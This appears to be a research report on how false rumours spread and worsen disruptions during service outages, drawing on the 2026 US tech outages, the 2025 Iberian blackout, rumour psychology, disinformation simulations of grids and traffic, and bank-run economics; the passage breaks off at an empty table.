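The biggest failures have ordinary explanations. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes its failure to a hidden Windows defect in the servers that connect users to their mailboxes. Planned maintenance had left fewer servers available, Microsoft had moved Teams traffic onto them, and North American use was at its daily peak. The servers would normally have handled that load, but the defect made them stop responding under it. The FAA blamed communication problems at several air traffic control centres. *What a doomsday cyberattack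 could look like* (Skinner, 2026) reports that Trump said "very, very old equipment" had "had a heart attack", and that officials added that the trouble began during an upgrade.

It was not absurd to suspect that the outages were linked, however. Hackers were active at the time. Skinner mentions a separate leak of JPMorgan Chase customer data, and Wilkins mentions malware that disrupted hundreds of websites. The outages could also have had a common cause other than an attack. Sabin reports that some companies attributed their disruptions to patching security flaws, which AI tools now find in large numbers. Installing a patch can break other systems that depend on the one being repaired. If that happened at several companies in the same week, AI contributed to the outages through the defenders' patching. Nobody has confirmed this, though, and it doesn't match Microsoft's account of its own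 failure. Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* reports that the company also denied that AI was responsible.

### How the outages helped the rumour

The posts themselves are the clearest evidence that the outages helped the rumour. One Spanish-language TikTok post claimed that the blackout had already begun and cited the Microsoft outage and the grounded flights as proof, according to a summary of work by PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Videos in French and Russian used the Microsoft outage in much the same way, according to Wilkins. A week earlier, people repeating the rumour could cite only an anonymous source and a coincidence of dates.

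The size of the effect is harder to judge. PeakMetrics, a firm that monitors social media, gave Sabin figures on the Microsoft outage. Speculative posts nearly tripled on the second day, when the failure had lasted more than 12 hours, and by then almost one in five posts offered an alternative explanation. This would fit with people speculating because they lacked answers. *Outlook outage* (Cabral and Combs, 2026) reports that Microsoft ruled out hackers on 13 November while it was still investigating, so for a time customers had been told that hackers weren't the cause but not what was. But speculative posts might have increased only because more people were posting about the outage. The rumour would also have drawn more attention anyway as the 17th approached.

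This was also the kind of partial outage that should most help a false story spread, because email was down for many people but TikTok, Facebook and X still worked.

Some of the people who exploited the outages wanted money. The doctored Trump video came from an account that urged viewers to buy cryptocurrency before the supposed blackout. PolitiFact found the original footage, from 9 November, in which Trump did not announce a blackout. An anonymous cryptocurrency account on X told readers they would wake up to $0.00 in the bank. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) debunked an invented post in which Trump supposedly told people to store at least 90 days of food and water.

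The AI-made airport video was a milder fake because flights really had stopped, and it exaggerated the disruption without inventing a cause. It appeared on Facebook on 14 November with the caption "USA airports yesterday" and showed passengers asleep on the floor. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reports that a detection tool flagged a still image from the video, and that the video contained identical women in identical pink hoodies, bodies that merged into each other and Coca-Cola posters announcing cancelled flights. The video could have made the disruption look worse than it was, but there is no evidence that it changed what anyone did, and someone without AI could have used old footage of a crowded terminal.

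### Were bots behind it?

PeakMetrics also found that suspected bots (accounts run by software) wrote about 30% of the posts promoting conspiracy theories about the outages. The firm studied social media discussion of six outages, using software to flag conspiratorial posts and accounts that were probably bots. The bots' share was 26% for Microsoft, 31% for Bank of America, 34% for Workday, and 28% among posts linking Chase's outage to other disruptions.

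These numbers mean little without knowing what share of ordinary posts bots write. Sabin gives that comparison only for Workday, where bots wrote 27% of the other posts, seven percentage points less than their share of the conspiratorial ones. If the ordinary level was similar for the other outages, bots were hardly more common among the Microsoft conspiracy theories than elsewhere. The figures also don't show that the theories would have spread a third less without bots, because they count posts and not the people who read or believed them. The software can misjudge accounts and posts, and Sabin reports no error rates.

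Nobody knows who ran the accounts. A PeakMetrics spokesperson said that most of the activity was aimed at "gaming the platforms' algorithms", and that there was some foreign influence, which the company could not quantify. PeakMetrics also saw a few accounts that belonged to foreign state media or were aligned with foreign governments. The best sign of coordination is that suspected bots circulated identical posts tying the Microsoft outage to the departure of Nvidia's chief executive and to bank failures in Japan and Paraguay. This could be an information operation in the sense used here, but it could as easily be spammers copying whatever is popular.

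Well-known people promoted the same idea under their own names. Senator Josh Hawley said it would be "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world" if the outages were unconnected. The activist Laura Loomer blamed foreign adversaries, without evidence, and urged Americans to keep cash on hand. Hawley's remark on the national news probably reached more people than most of the bots did, though no one has published a comparison.

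### Generators, propane and bottled water

Walmart said shoppers stocked up on propane, bottled water and camping gear after the Microsoft outage and the ground stop (Mion, 2026, *Walmart shoppers stocked up on emergency supplies after series of tech outages*). CBS News' *Consumers stock their doomsday pantries as tech outages cause jitters* describes a surge in sales of generators and canned goods at Walmart and Costco.

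The figures for Costco are more detailed. NewsRadio 600 WMT's *Tech Outages Spur Panic Buying At Costco* (2026) cites estimates from the research firm Mizuho that Costco's comparable US sales, which exclude the effect of newly opened shops, were 11% to 12% higher than a year earlier in the last week of October, up from growth of 6% to 7% earlier in the month. The station attributes the surge to the outages, but that week ended on 1 November, 11 days before Microsoft's email failed. dpa-AFX's *Costco October Net Sales Rise* (2026) had already reported on 4 November that Costco's total net sales rose 12.6% in the four weeks to 1 November.

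The outages therefore can't explain the October rise. A rumour might explain some of it. The post about 17 countries telling citizens to store food dates from 27 October, and Mizuho's analyst mentioned "apocalyptic concerns flaring up across social media". But the story about the 17th had barely started to spread, and most of its documented early audience read Russian or Portuguese. Americans also had other reasons to worry that autumn, including a war with Iran, and Costco's strong sales that week may have had nothing to do with worry.

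The November figures are better evidence of stockpiling, because they include generators, which people who feared a blackout would be likely to buy. By the middle of the month, 21 of the 26 expensive generators that Mizuho tracked on Costco's website had sold out. Mizuho expected comparable US sales to grow by more than 10% in November. *AI电网危机恐慌下 Stifel揭秘Costco销售大增* (2026), a Chinese financial news item from CFi.CN, reports growth of 8.7% on Costco's "core" measure, which may differ slightly from the measure Mizuho used. If growth of 6% to 7% was normal, that leaves only about two percentage points for stockpiling, Black Friday and everything else. Analysts at the investment bank Stifel attributed part of the growth to wealthier members who feared that AI would bring down the power grid, and warned that it might not last.

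It is also hard to separate the effect of the rumour from that of the outages. Someone who buys bottled water after a week of failures may just be taking a sensible precaution, without having heard of 17 November. Daily sales figures, which the retailers have, could help to tell the two apart. Purchases driven by the rumour should have peaked just before the 17th and dropped once the day passed quietly, while those driven by the outages should have followed the failures. The rumour probably led to some generator sales, but nobody can yet say how many.

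The denials didn't immediately stop people from buying supplies. On 16 November, Briceño (2026) explained in *No evidence that a U.S. blackout is expected Nov. 17* that the only national event due the next day was the alert test. PBS News' *Debunking social media posts that claim a 90-day blackout will start* (2026) reported that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had said there was no need to stockpile. By then, the fear had been spreading for two weeks. Fewer people might have bought supplies if the denials had come sooner, but the denials may still have prevented some purchases, which sales figures wouldn't show.

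### No sign of an effect on the outages

A loop would have formed only if frightened people had caused another outage or prolonged one. Their shopping was unlikely to do either, because buying a generator puts no load on an email server or an air traffic control network.

The banks are a better candidate, because the rumour was about vanishing bank balances and they failed the day before the date it named. Even Karoline Leavitt, Trump's former press secretary, said she had been checking her account "with a little bit of worry". Enough customers doing the same could have overloaded a bank's app. Microsoft's failure shows that heavy but ordinary use can expose a hidden defect.

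However, no published evidence shows that this happened. Neither the banks nor US officials have reported an unusual rush of logins or withdrawals before the outages, and customers who log in after an app has failed can't have caused the failure. As with PrivatBank in 2022, the banks' login records could show whether a rush came before the failure.

Politicians also reacted, but without affecting any service. Members of both parties asked for briefings, and a House committee questioned Mullin and senior intelligence and FBI officials (Putterman, 2026, *Fact-checking Mullin hearing on FAA, tech outages*). This took up officials' time, but there is no report that anyone shut down a working system because of the rumour.

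### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Something similar had happened in Europe the year before. On 28 April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity. Claims of a cyberattack spread within hours, including a fake CNN report that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had blamed Russia. The next day, Spain's grid operator ruled out a cyberattack on its systems. In June, a government investigation concluded that voltage had risen out of control and caused power stations to disconnect.

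In Spain and Portugal the false story followed the outage, so the link from outage to story is easier to see than in the American case. The story also had less time to spread, and many people could no longer read or forward it as the backup batteries at mobile phone masts ran down. They turned to battery-powered radios, which carried news from broadcasters rather than strangers. During the American outages people still had working phones, and the rumour had already been spreading for more than a week when the power failed.

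People in Spain and Portugal also bought water, torches and batteries, but the blackout and failing card payments were reason enough without a rumour. Engineers restarted the grid with hydroelectric plants and electricity from France and Morocco, and most of the power was back by the next morning. There is no evidence that the false claims delayed their work.

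## Why do false stories spread when services fail?

People pass on unverified stories largely because they want to know what is happening and whether they are in danger. A failed service makes both questions more urgent and harder to answer. Psychological research since the Second World War supports most of the link between outages and rumours. People spread more rumours when they are uncertain or anxious, and news of a cyberattack makes people anxious. But the experiments test the steps between a failed service and a shared rumour separately. An outage also cuts some of the channels people use to spread rumours.

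### The basic law of rumour

In the 1940s the American psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed that the amount of rumour in circulation, R, varies with the importance of the subject to the people concerned, i, multiplied by the ambiguity of the evidence about it, a:

R ∼ i × a

Because the formula multiplies importance by ambiguity, it predicts no rumour when either is zero. People don't speculate about a fault in a machine they never use, or about a power cut that the electricity company announced a week earlier, along with when it would end. A cyber disruption tends to raise both importance and ambiguity. If a failure made the state of the phone network twice as important to residents and three times as unclear, the formula would predict six times as much rumour.

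That precision is misleading, because Allport and Postman had no rumour data behind the formula. They adapted it from earlier work on how people predict events, and later researchers found importance hard to measure. In *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, Schachter and Burdick (1955) planted a rumour among people who were already confused about events. It spread far more, and set off far more new speculation, when the issue mattered to them. This supports the role of importance but doesn't test whether the two factors multiply, since confusion was widespread throughout. Schachter and Burdick also found no sign that the planted story changed as it spread, although they had expected it to because of laboratory studies in which each person retells a story to the next. A false story that an attacker words carefully may therefore reach people fairly intact.

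In a 1991 review of the research, the psychologist Ralph Rosnow argued that the formula neglected emotion. His version has four ingredients: general uncertainty, personal anxiety, a stake in the outcome, and credulity, or readiness to believe the story. In one test of the role of anxiety, students had to retake an examination aloud. While they waited, half watched a classmate fail and the other half went over easy sample questions. Those who had seen the failure repeated rumours more eagerly. The students repeated reassuring rumours as often as alarming ones, so anxious people may want an explanation of any kind.

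More recent evidence supports this. Sun and Xie (2026), in *Do Heuristic Cues Affect Misinformation Sharing?*, combined 31 studies and found that, of the five influences they compared, anxiety had the strongest link to sharing misinformation. The correlation was 0.34, so anxiety statistically accounts for about 12% of the variation in sharing. A correlation can't show which causes which, and a frightening rumour may well make people anxious.

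In *A Multilevel Analysis of Rumor Transmission*, Pezzo and Beckstead studied rumours after a student's sudden death from meningitis and during the sniper shootings around Washington, DC. They mainly compared the rumours each person passed on with those the same person kept back. Belief in a rumour strongly affected whether people passed it on. Anxiety about it typically had no overall effect, though it changed how much belief mattered. These results are compatible with Sun and Xie's if anxious people share more stories in total but choose the ones they believe. In that case, an outage would lead people to share more rumours, and the most credible ones would spread most.

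Diminished trust in official information is also among the conditions that favour rumour, according to *Rumors Have Rules*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology by Emma Spiro and Kate Starbird, who study online rumours. They take the idea from the sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani, who saw rumour as the news people make for themselves when the usual sources don't supply enough. An outage can create such a shortage even where people fully trust their officials, but where they don't, restoring the official website will not end it.

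### Working out what happened

In 1954, residents of Bellingham, in Washington state, noticed small pits in their car windscreens. Some blamed teenagers with BB guns, according to American Scientist's *Rumors Have Rules*. People in nearby towns then checked their own windscreens and found pits too. Suggested causes grew to include sand fleas, cosmic rays and fallout from hydrogen bomb tests, and within a week people around Seattle, 145 kilometres away, were reporting damage. The usual explanation is that ordinary wear had caused most of the pits and nobody had looked for them before. A report of a cyberattack could similarly lead phone customers to notice dropped calls that they would have ignored the week before.

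The psychologist Nicholas DiFonzo calls this process "collective sense making" in RIT's *The Truth about Rumors and Why We Believe Them*. He and Prashant Bordia define a rumour, as quoted in Starbird et al. (2016), as unverified information that circulates in ambiguous or threatening situations and helps people understand them and manage the risk. Such a rumour can be true. The threat can be to people's jobs or their lives, and the examples in DiFonzo and Bordia's *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends* include office talk of redundancies and the rumours after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami.

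The best counts of false rumours and their corrections come from the Boston Marathon bombing of 15 April 2013, which killed three people. In *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, Starbird, Maddock and colleagues (2014) collected about 10.6 million tweets over the following six days, picked three false rumours, and sorted the tweets about each into those that spread it and those that corrected it.

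| False rumour | Tweets spreading it | Tweets correcting it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An eight-year-old girl died while running the marathon | 90,668 | 2,046 | 44 to 1 |
| US government agents or contractors carried out the bombing | 3,793 | 212 | 18 to 1 |
| A missing student was one of the bombers | 22,819 | 4,485 | 5 to 1 |

The first rumour began with a true report that an eight-year-old spectator had died. About 45 minutes later, a Twitter user mistakenly assumed that the child was a girl and had been running. Four minutes after that, another user knowingly attached a photograph of an unrelated girl. Most of the people who then shared the story probably meant well, though the counts cover only what they posted, not their motives.

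The other two rumours ended differently. Tweets naming the student jumped from 40 in ten minutes to 4,690 in the early hours of 19 April, after users claimed that police had identified him. Corrections had already begun to overtake the rumour when the authorities named the real suspects a few hours later, and it soon almost disappeared. The story about government agents came back even after police had caught the surviving bomber, and the people correcting it were mostly not talking to the people spreading it. An authoritative answer seems to work well against a rumour that fills a specific gap in what people know, such as who the second suspect is, but badly against one that rests on distrust of whoever gives the answer.

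These ratios are not necessarily typical. An earlier study of Twitter after the 2010 earthquake in Chile found about as many denials of false rumours as repetitions. Starbird and colleagues also searched by keyword, so they would have missed corrections that used other words, and their data collection was interrupted several times. Security Magazine's *During Disasters, Active Twitter Users Likely to Spread Falsehoods* describes later research on four false rumours, two from Boston and two from Hurricane Sandy, which found that 86 to 91% of active Twitter users spread them. That figure presumably excludes people who read a rumour but posted nothing.

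Twitter kept working throughout, so none of this evidence measures how rumours spread during an outage. But Boston did have a small outage when mobile networks jammed under the volume of calls. The Associated Press, citing an official, reported that the authorities had shut the networks down to stop anyone from setting off more bombs by phone. The phone companies denied it.

### Fear and trust after a cyberattack

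Experiments show fairly consistently that news of a cyberattack makes people anxious. In *Cyberterrorism* (2017), Gross, Canetti and Vashdi describe three studies in which 1,124, 909 and 592 people watched video clips of simulated attacks. Clips of deadly attacks and clips of attacks that caused only economic loss both made viewers more stressed and more aware of risk. In *How Cyberattacks Terrorize*, Canetti, Gross and colleagues randomly assigned people to a simulated cyberattack or to no attack. The attack made people more likely to say they felt threatened, and saliva tests suggested that cortisol, a stress hormone, was part of the reason.

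In *Cyberattacks, Psychological Distress, and Military Escalation*, Shandler, Gross and Canetti (2023) pooled 18 of their own group's experiments, with 6,020 participants in the United States, Britain and Israel. Many participants watched a professionally made news report about an attack on a rail or water network, then answered questions about their anxiety, anger and sense of threat. People who saw a cyberattack were 0.70 standard deviations more distressed than people who saw no attack (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 1.00), which puts the average viewer above roughly three-quarters of the comparison group. The difference in distress between a cyberattack and a conventional attack was only −0.07 standard deviations (−0.14 to 0.00).

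However, the researchers gave the two kinds of attack identical consequences, including deaths in some experiments. Their result therefore means that a deadly cyberattack upsets people about as much as an equally deadly bombing, not that losing mobile data for an evening would upset them that much.

Multiplying the 0.70 by Sun and Xie's correlation of 0.34 gives about 0.24, so a rough guess is that anxiety alone might raise rumour sharing by a quarter of a standard deviation after news of an attack. That increase is modest, even though the estimate generously assumes that anxiety causes sharing and that the participants' distress was mostly anxiety. But the estimate leaves out the uncertainty that an outage creates, which could easily matter more.

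The evidence about trust is more mixed. On the night of 9 September 2020, ransomware disabled 30 servers at the university hospital in Düsseldorf. The hospital sent a 78-year-old patient who needed emergency surgery to another city, and she died soon afterwards. About three weeks later, Ryan Shandler and Miguel Alberto Gomez began a survey of 707 residents of the surrounding state. They asked which of several events had recently happened in Düsseldorf, then matched those who picked the ransomware attack with similar people who didn't, which left 595 respondents. Those who knew of the attack were less confident that the government could prevent future ones, by 0.20 points on a six-point scale (0.02 to 0.37).

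Shandler and Gomez attribute this drop to dread, which they say lowered confidence more strongly than anger at the attack raised it. Their figures don't really support this explanation. A point of dread reduced confidence nearly three times as much as a point of anger raised it, but people who knew of the attack also had about three times as much extra anger as extra dread, so the two effects (+0.067 for anger and −0.061 for dread) almost exactly cancel. Something else must account for the drop, possibly a difference between people who follow such news and people who don't.

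Their finding about knowledge is more relevant to rumour. Respondents who knew many details of the attack felt less dread than those who knew only that it had happened, and their confidence did not fall as clearly. In Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), Shandler concludes of the public, "It's the lack of information that scares them". That inference is reasonable, but calmer people may instead find it easier to follow the details.

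In *The limits of cyberattacks in eroding political trust*, Matzkin, Shandler and Canetti (2024) showed simulated attacks on critical infrastructure to 607 Americans, 594 Britons and 627 Israelis. Trust in the government's ability to protect people didn't fall in any of the three countries, and in the United States it rose, because the attacks made people angry. But in *Cyberattacks Shake Voters' Trust in Elections, Regardless of Party*, Shandler, DeMattee and Schneier (2025) surveyed more than 3,000 American voters around the 2024 election and found that fictional news reports of cyberattacks lowered trust in the vote, even when the target was the power grid. Perhaps people still trust the government's defences in general but start to doubt the particular computer systems they rely on.

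When a rumour about poisoned water spreads, it matters most whether residents believe the water company's denial. Confidence in a government's defences or in a vote count is a poor proxy for that trust. People's prior beliefs probably matter too. *Fear over facts* (Dor, Shandler and colleagues, 2024) happened to survey the same people immediately before and after a real cyberattack on an Israeli hospital, and found that their interpretation of the attack depended heavily on how threatening they already considered cyberattacks to be. The same outage may therefore make some residents receptive to a story of sabotage but not others.

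### Which channels survive

How much an outage helps a rumour spread depends on which communication channels still work. The figures below are invented for an example city where a correction persuades half of the believers it reaches.

| What still works | People who hear and believe the story | Share of them the correction reaches | People who still believe it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 40,000 | 60% | 28,000 |
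| Private chats, but not official alerts | 40,000 | 20% | 36,000 |
| Battery radios, but not phones | 10,000 | 60% | 7,000 |
| Only word of mouth | 10,000 | 0% | 10,000 |

False stories spread most when official alerts fail, because people still hear the rumour but most no longer hear the correction. They spread least when phones fail but radio still works, as in Spain and Portugal in April 2025. Broadcasters carry far more official news than neighbours' speculation, so an attacker who silenced them would mostly be removing corrections.

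In the last row, few people hear the story, but nobody who believes it finds out that it is false. The table assumes that people are equally likely to believe a story no matter which services have failed. If a total blackout made them three times as likely to believe what they heard, 30,000 people would end up misled, slightly more than on a normal day.

Researchers have mostly measured the effect of communications shutdowns on protest, which is only indirect evidence about rumour. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour studied Egypt's shutdown of the internet and mobile phones on 28 January 2011 and found that protests spread to more parts of Cairo that day. He argued that people who could no longer follow events from home went out to see for themselves. But the 28th was a Friday, and organisers had already called for mass demonstrations after prayers. Governments tend to cut communications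 when they expect trouble, so it is hard to separate the effects of a shutdown from the effects of whatever prompted it.

Hurricane Katrina is a more direct example of rumours spreading without reliable phones. After the storm wrecked much of the network in New Orleans in 2005, officials and journalists repeated stories of mass murder in the Superdome, a stadium sheltering thousands of people. Six people had died there, none of them by murder. Some of these stories also circulated inside the stadium, but the people there had little chance to correct the versions that reached the rest of the country. A local blackout can therefore feed rumours elsewhere, where phones and televisions work but there are no witnesses. An attacker might be able to mislead a whole country by cutting off only one city.

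### Do people panic?

Researchers who study disasters have long argued that mass panic is rare. The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli found that people seldom flee without regard for others, and do so mainly when they think they are about to be trapped. After the London bombings of July 2005, passengers sat in dark, smoky Underground carriages, many not knowing what had happened or whether help was coming. John Drury and colleagues collected survivors' accounts and found many more descriptions of strangers helping each other than of selfish behaviour. Survivors may be reluctant to admit pushing past someone, but they would have less reason to hide that others did.

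Power cuts usually pass calmly too. The blackout of August 2003 affected around 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Many New Yorkers first feared another terrorist attack, less than two years after September 11th, but most simply walked home. New York's blackout in July 1977 is the famous exception, with widespread looting and arson and more than 3,000 arrests. The outage alone can't explain the difference, and accounts of 1977 usually point to the city's unemployment and near-bankruptcy.

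Officials who fear public panic can do harm by withholding bad news, which leaves people with more unanswered questions. The disaster researchers Lee Clarke and Caron Chess use the term "elite panic" partly for this fear among people in charge.

Research on panic gives good reason to worry less about stampedes and looting, but much less reason to worry less about overloaded services, because even calm people who sensibly call their families can jam a weakened phone network.

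## How can a false story make a disruption worse?

A false story makes a disruption worse when people act on it in ways that overload a weakened service, tie up the staff who keep it running or drain its money. Simulations suggest that fake messages could black out part of a city or clog its streets, but these simulations rely on what people say they would do. Real cases have been smaller and less clear-cut. Rumours have kept emergency dispatchers busy, interrupted disaster relief and helped to close a bank for a weekend. Banking is the best-understood case, because economists can explain why even depositors who think the story is false might withdraw their money.

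### Overloading the grid and the roads

Power lines can carry only a limited load, so a grid that can supply a city over a whole day can still fail if too many people use electricity in the same hour. *How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid* (Raman, AlShebli and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a false message could cause such a failure in Greater London without any hacking. In the scenario, residents receive a message falsely offering cheap electricity during peak hours, and some of them shift their use into those hours, for example by charging their electric cars.

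The details of London's local grid are secret, so the researchers built a model of it by running lines along the city's streets from nine real substations. In this model, a line shut off if its peak load rose more than 10% above normal, and every line beyond it shut off too. When 20% of people owned electric cars and 17% of people acted on the message, 35.4% of consumers lost power.

With more spare capacity, far fewer consumers lost power. When lines could take an extra 15%, the same response cut off only 5.9% of consumers, and at 20% it cut off 1.4%. This is probably the study's most important result for a combined attack, because hackers could use up that spare capacity. Raman and colleagues modelled an intact grid, but disabling part of a real one could push its load onto the rest. A fake offer that would do little on an ordinary evening might then cause a second failure.

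The researchers surveyed 5,124 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, to estimate how many might act on such a message. Participants saw a text offering half-price electricity from 8 to 10 p.m. They rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to change their electricity use and how likely they were to forward the message. The researchers turned these ratings into probabilities and simulated one round of forwarding in networks of a million people. In the simulations, between 3.2% and 26.8% of the population acted on the message, depending on the assumptions and on whether 10, 20 or 30% of people received the original.

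In a city where 15% of people own electric cars and 30% receive the original message, an estimated 9.4% to 26.8% of people would act on it. The resulting blackout would affect between 5.6% and 100% of residents. The study shows that a large blackout is possible on a heavily loaded grid, but the range is too wide to give much indication of how likely one is. The model also leaves out anything the electricity company might do to prevent a blackout.

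Waniek, Raman and colleagues (2021), in *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks*, studied Chicago's roads in a similar way. On the same kind of scale, 89% of the 3,301 people shown a text about an accident gave at least a 6 for their likelihood of taking another route, as did 97% of the 1,000 people shown a sign saying that the road ahead was closed. A text about a one-day sale at a large shop was less persuasive, and 50% of the 1,000 people who saw it gave at least a 6 for going to the sale.

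The researchers then simulated a day with more than five million car journeys and false alerts at ten places. About 1,100 journeys took at least an hour longer than usual if a quarter of drivers obeyed the alerts, and about 29,300 did if three-quarters obeyed, still well under 1% of the total. When half obeyed, 9.28% of drivers had slower journeys, but 7.33% had faster ones because the diverted cars left room on other roads. The fake sale clogged the streets around the shop but hardly affected journeys that stayed more than a kilometre away.

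So false traffic alerts would probably cause patches of bad congestion without stopping traffic across Chicago. They could do more harm if one of those patches lay between an ambulance and a hospital, a situation the study didn't model. But the simulation may overstate the congestion, because it assumes that people keep believing the alerts for 24 hours. Drivers who pass a supposedly closed road and find it open would tell others, and navigation apps would show traffic moving along it.

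### Would people do what they say?

Both surveys measure intentions, and both groups of researchers acknowledge that real behaviour may differ. Raman and colleagues tried to correct for exaggeration. In their most cautious version, they assumed that someone who answered 5 out of 10 had a 12.5% chance of acting instead of 50%. But even that version treats everyone who answered 10 as certain to act. The participants had also just read the message with nothing else to do, whereas many real recipients would be busy and might never open it.

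In 2006 Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions, and found that behaviour changed only about half as much (0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.66). Those experiments were mostly about matters like exercise and diet, which take more effort than plugging in a car at a different hour, so the gap between intention and behaviour could be smaller for a fake electricity offer.

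A text message has shifted a whole state's electricity demand almost at once, though it lowered demand rather than raising it. On 6 September 2022, during a heatwave, California's emergency office sent an alert to millions of phones asking people to save power. Demand fell by about 1.2 gigawatts within minutes, a little over 2% of that day's record peak. This was much smaller than the 10% overload in the London model, but the comparison is rough because a charging car can draw more power than most of what the Californians switched off. The Californians were also responding to a genuine official warning and had a good reason to help.

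Customers have made at least one cyber disruption much worse without being deceived. In May 2021 the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, shut it down for five days after ransomware hit the company's business computers. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, draining a supply that was already short, and at the peak roughly 16,000 petrol stations had run out. Some were in Florida, which gets most of its fuel by ship, so drivers must have caused much of the shortage there themselves. A false story could presumably cause a similar rush, but only if people believed it as widely as they believed the national news about the pipeline.

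### Getting in the way of responders

In September 2020, as wildfires forced tens of thousands of people in Oregon from their homes, a rumour spread online that left-wing activists were starting the fires. In one version, police had arrested six activists. The sheriff's office in Douglas County said questions about this version were overrunning its emergency dispatchers and other staff. The FBI investigated several of the reports, found them untrue and said they were taking time away from local fire and police agencies. In some places, armed residents set up roadblocks and stopped drivers, including journalists.

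Many of the people who called the sheriff presumably just wanted to know if the story was true. Checking a rumour is normally sensible, but here it put them in the same queue as people who believed the story and people with emergencies. How much harm this did is unknown, because the county did not publish how many calls it received or how long urgent callers waited.

Four years later, threats interrupted relief work in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene had knocked out power, roads and much of the mobile network in the west of the state in late September 2024. False stories then spread that FEMA, the federal disaster agency, was withholding supplies or seizing people's land. On 12 October, officials told relief workers in Rutherford County to leave after a report that National Guard soldiers had met truckloads of armed militia who were hunting FEMA staff. FEMA stopped going door to door in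 some areas, so residents had to come to its teams at fixed sites. It resumed the visits within days.

Police arrested a 44-year-old man with a rifle and a handgun, who later told reporters he had believed posts saying supplies were being withheld. But the sheriff's office found that he had acted alone, and there were no truckloads of militia. The original rumours may have led one man to threaten FEMA. A second false report, spread among officials, then turned that threat into a wider withdrawal. FEMA's caution was reasonable given what it had heard, and even one armed man was a danger to nearby workers. No one has published an estimate of how many households had their help delayed by the pause.

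Neither case involved hackers, and fire and wind caused the damage to services. But the cases show that ordinary residents who mean no harm can make a disruption worse by acting on a false story. This can happen even when few people believe the story, if one of them is armed.

### Why a sound bank can fail

Banks let customers withdraw their deposits at any time but lend most of the money out for years. A bank can therefore be solvent, with assets worth more than it owes, and still be illiquid, unable to turn those assets into cash quickly without heavy losses. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) showed that this mismatch is enough to make a run possible even at a healthy bank. As Money and Banking's *Bank Runs and Panics* explains, the first customers to arrive get all their money and the last may get nothing, so anyone who expects a run has a reason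 to withdraw immediately.

*Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) gives a simple example. A hundred people each deposit $1 in a bank. The bank invests the $100 in projects that will double in value if left alone but return only the original sum if ended early. It promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and about $1.81 to anyone who waits. Normally 25 people need their money early. The bank cashes in $32 of its investments to pay them, and the remaining $68 grows to $136, enough to pay the other 75 what they were promised.

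Now suppose a depositor who could wait thinks that many others will withdraw early. Each early payment uses up $1.28 of investments, leaving less to grow. If more than 56.25% of depositors withdraw early, those who wait will get less than $1.28 each, so withdrawing early becomes sensible for them too. The bank can't pay the 79th person to withdraw in full. Nothing has gone wrong with its investments, and everyone would have been better off if those who could wait had done so.

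A depositor's best choice therefore depends on what other depositors will do. Diamond points out that a newspaper story about a bank's poor performance could start a run even if many readers knew it was inaccurate, because they might expect others to act on it. This makes a bank rumour harder to correct than a rumour about poisoned water. A resident who learns that the water is safe can drink it whatever the neighbours think, but a depositor who learns that the bank is sound also needs to know that the other depositors know this too.

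The same example suggests that most bank rumours should fail. A depositor who expects 27% of customers to withdraw early, only slightly more than usual, still does better by waiting. A story can start a run at a sound bank only if it reaches a large share of depositors and they believe it has reached the others.

### How an outage looks to a depositor

When a banking app stops working, the customer sees the same error message whether the bank has a broken server or no money. The bank will say the problem is technical, but a bank running out of cash might say that too. An outage is also visible to all customers at once, which makes it the kind of shared signal that Diamond's argument requires.

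Large depositors may have reason to withdraw their money even if they are sure the bank is solvent. Duffie and Younger (2019), in *Cyber Runs*, point out that companies need constant access to their deposits to pay bills and wages. A company locked out of its account on payday can't use it to pay wages, even if the money is still there. Long relationships between banks and their customers tend to slow ordinary runs, but after a cyberattack a company can move its money without implying that it doubts the bank's finances. Customers of a second bank might then withdraw in case the hackers have reached that one too, and their withdrawals could threaten it even if the hackers haven't.

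However, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) note in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* that an attack may stop a bank from paying anyone, which leaves clients with less to gain by being first in the queue. They add that clients may still run from the parts of the bank that work, because they can't tell how far the damage extends. A partial outage is probably more dangerous than a full one, because it frightens customers without stopping them from withdrawing.

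The best real example of a message setting off a run comes from Bulgaria, and Duffie and Younger mention it only in a footnote. On 27 June 2014, after emails claimed that First Investment Bank was short of cash, customers withdrew about 800 million levs (roughly 400 million euros) in a few hours. The withdrawals led the bank to close its branches until Monday, and it reopened with the help of a large government credit line. But the authorities had taken over another big Bulgarian bank a week earlier and depositors were already nervous, so the emails might have had very little effect in a calmer month.

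The International Monetary Fund has so far found no significant bank runs after cyberattacks, but it did find modest and somewhat lasting deposit outflows from smaller US banks, according to Blueprint's *Rising cyber threats pose serious concerns for financial stability*. Those customers were responding to real incidents, so the outflows don't show what a false story would add.

### A run, hour by hour

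A hypothetical bank owes its depositors $10 billion. It has $2 billion in cash and $9 billion in loans, so its assets exceed its debts by $1 billion. If it has to sell loans in a hurry, buyers will pay only 80 cents on the dollar.

On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion in ten hours, according to Axios' *The largest bank run in history* (2023). That is $4.2 billion, or about 2% of the bank's assets, each hour. At the same percentage rate, the invented bank would lose about $220 million an hour, which the table calls the steady run. In the growing run, customers withdraw $100 million in the first hour, and the amount doubles every hour as more of them hear the story. The last column adds an outage in which the app fails after two hours and works again two hours later. During the outage, the branches pay out $50 million an hour.

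| End of hour | Cash left in steady run ($ million) | Cash left in growing run ($ million) | Cash left in growing run with outage ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
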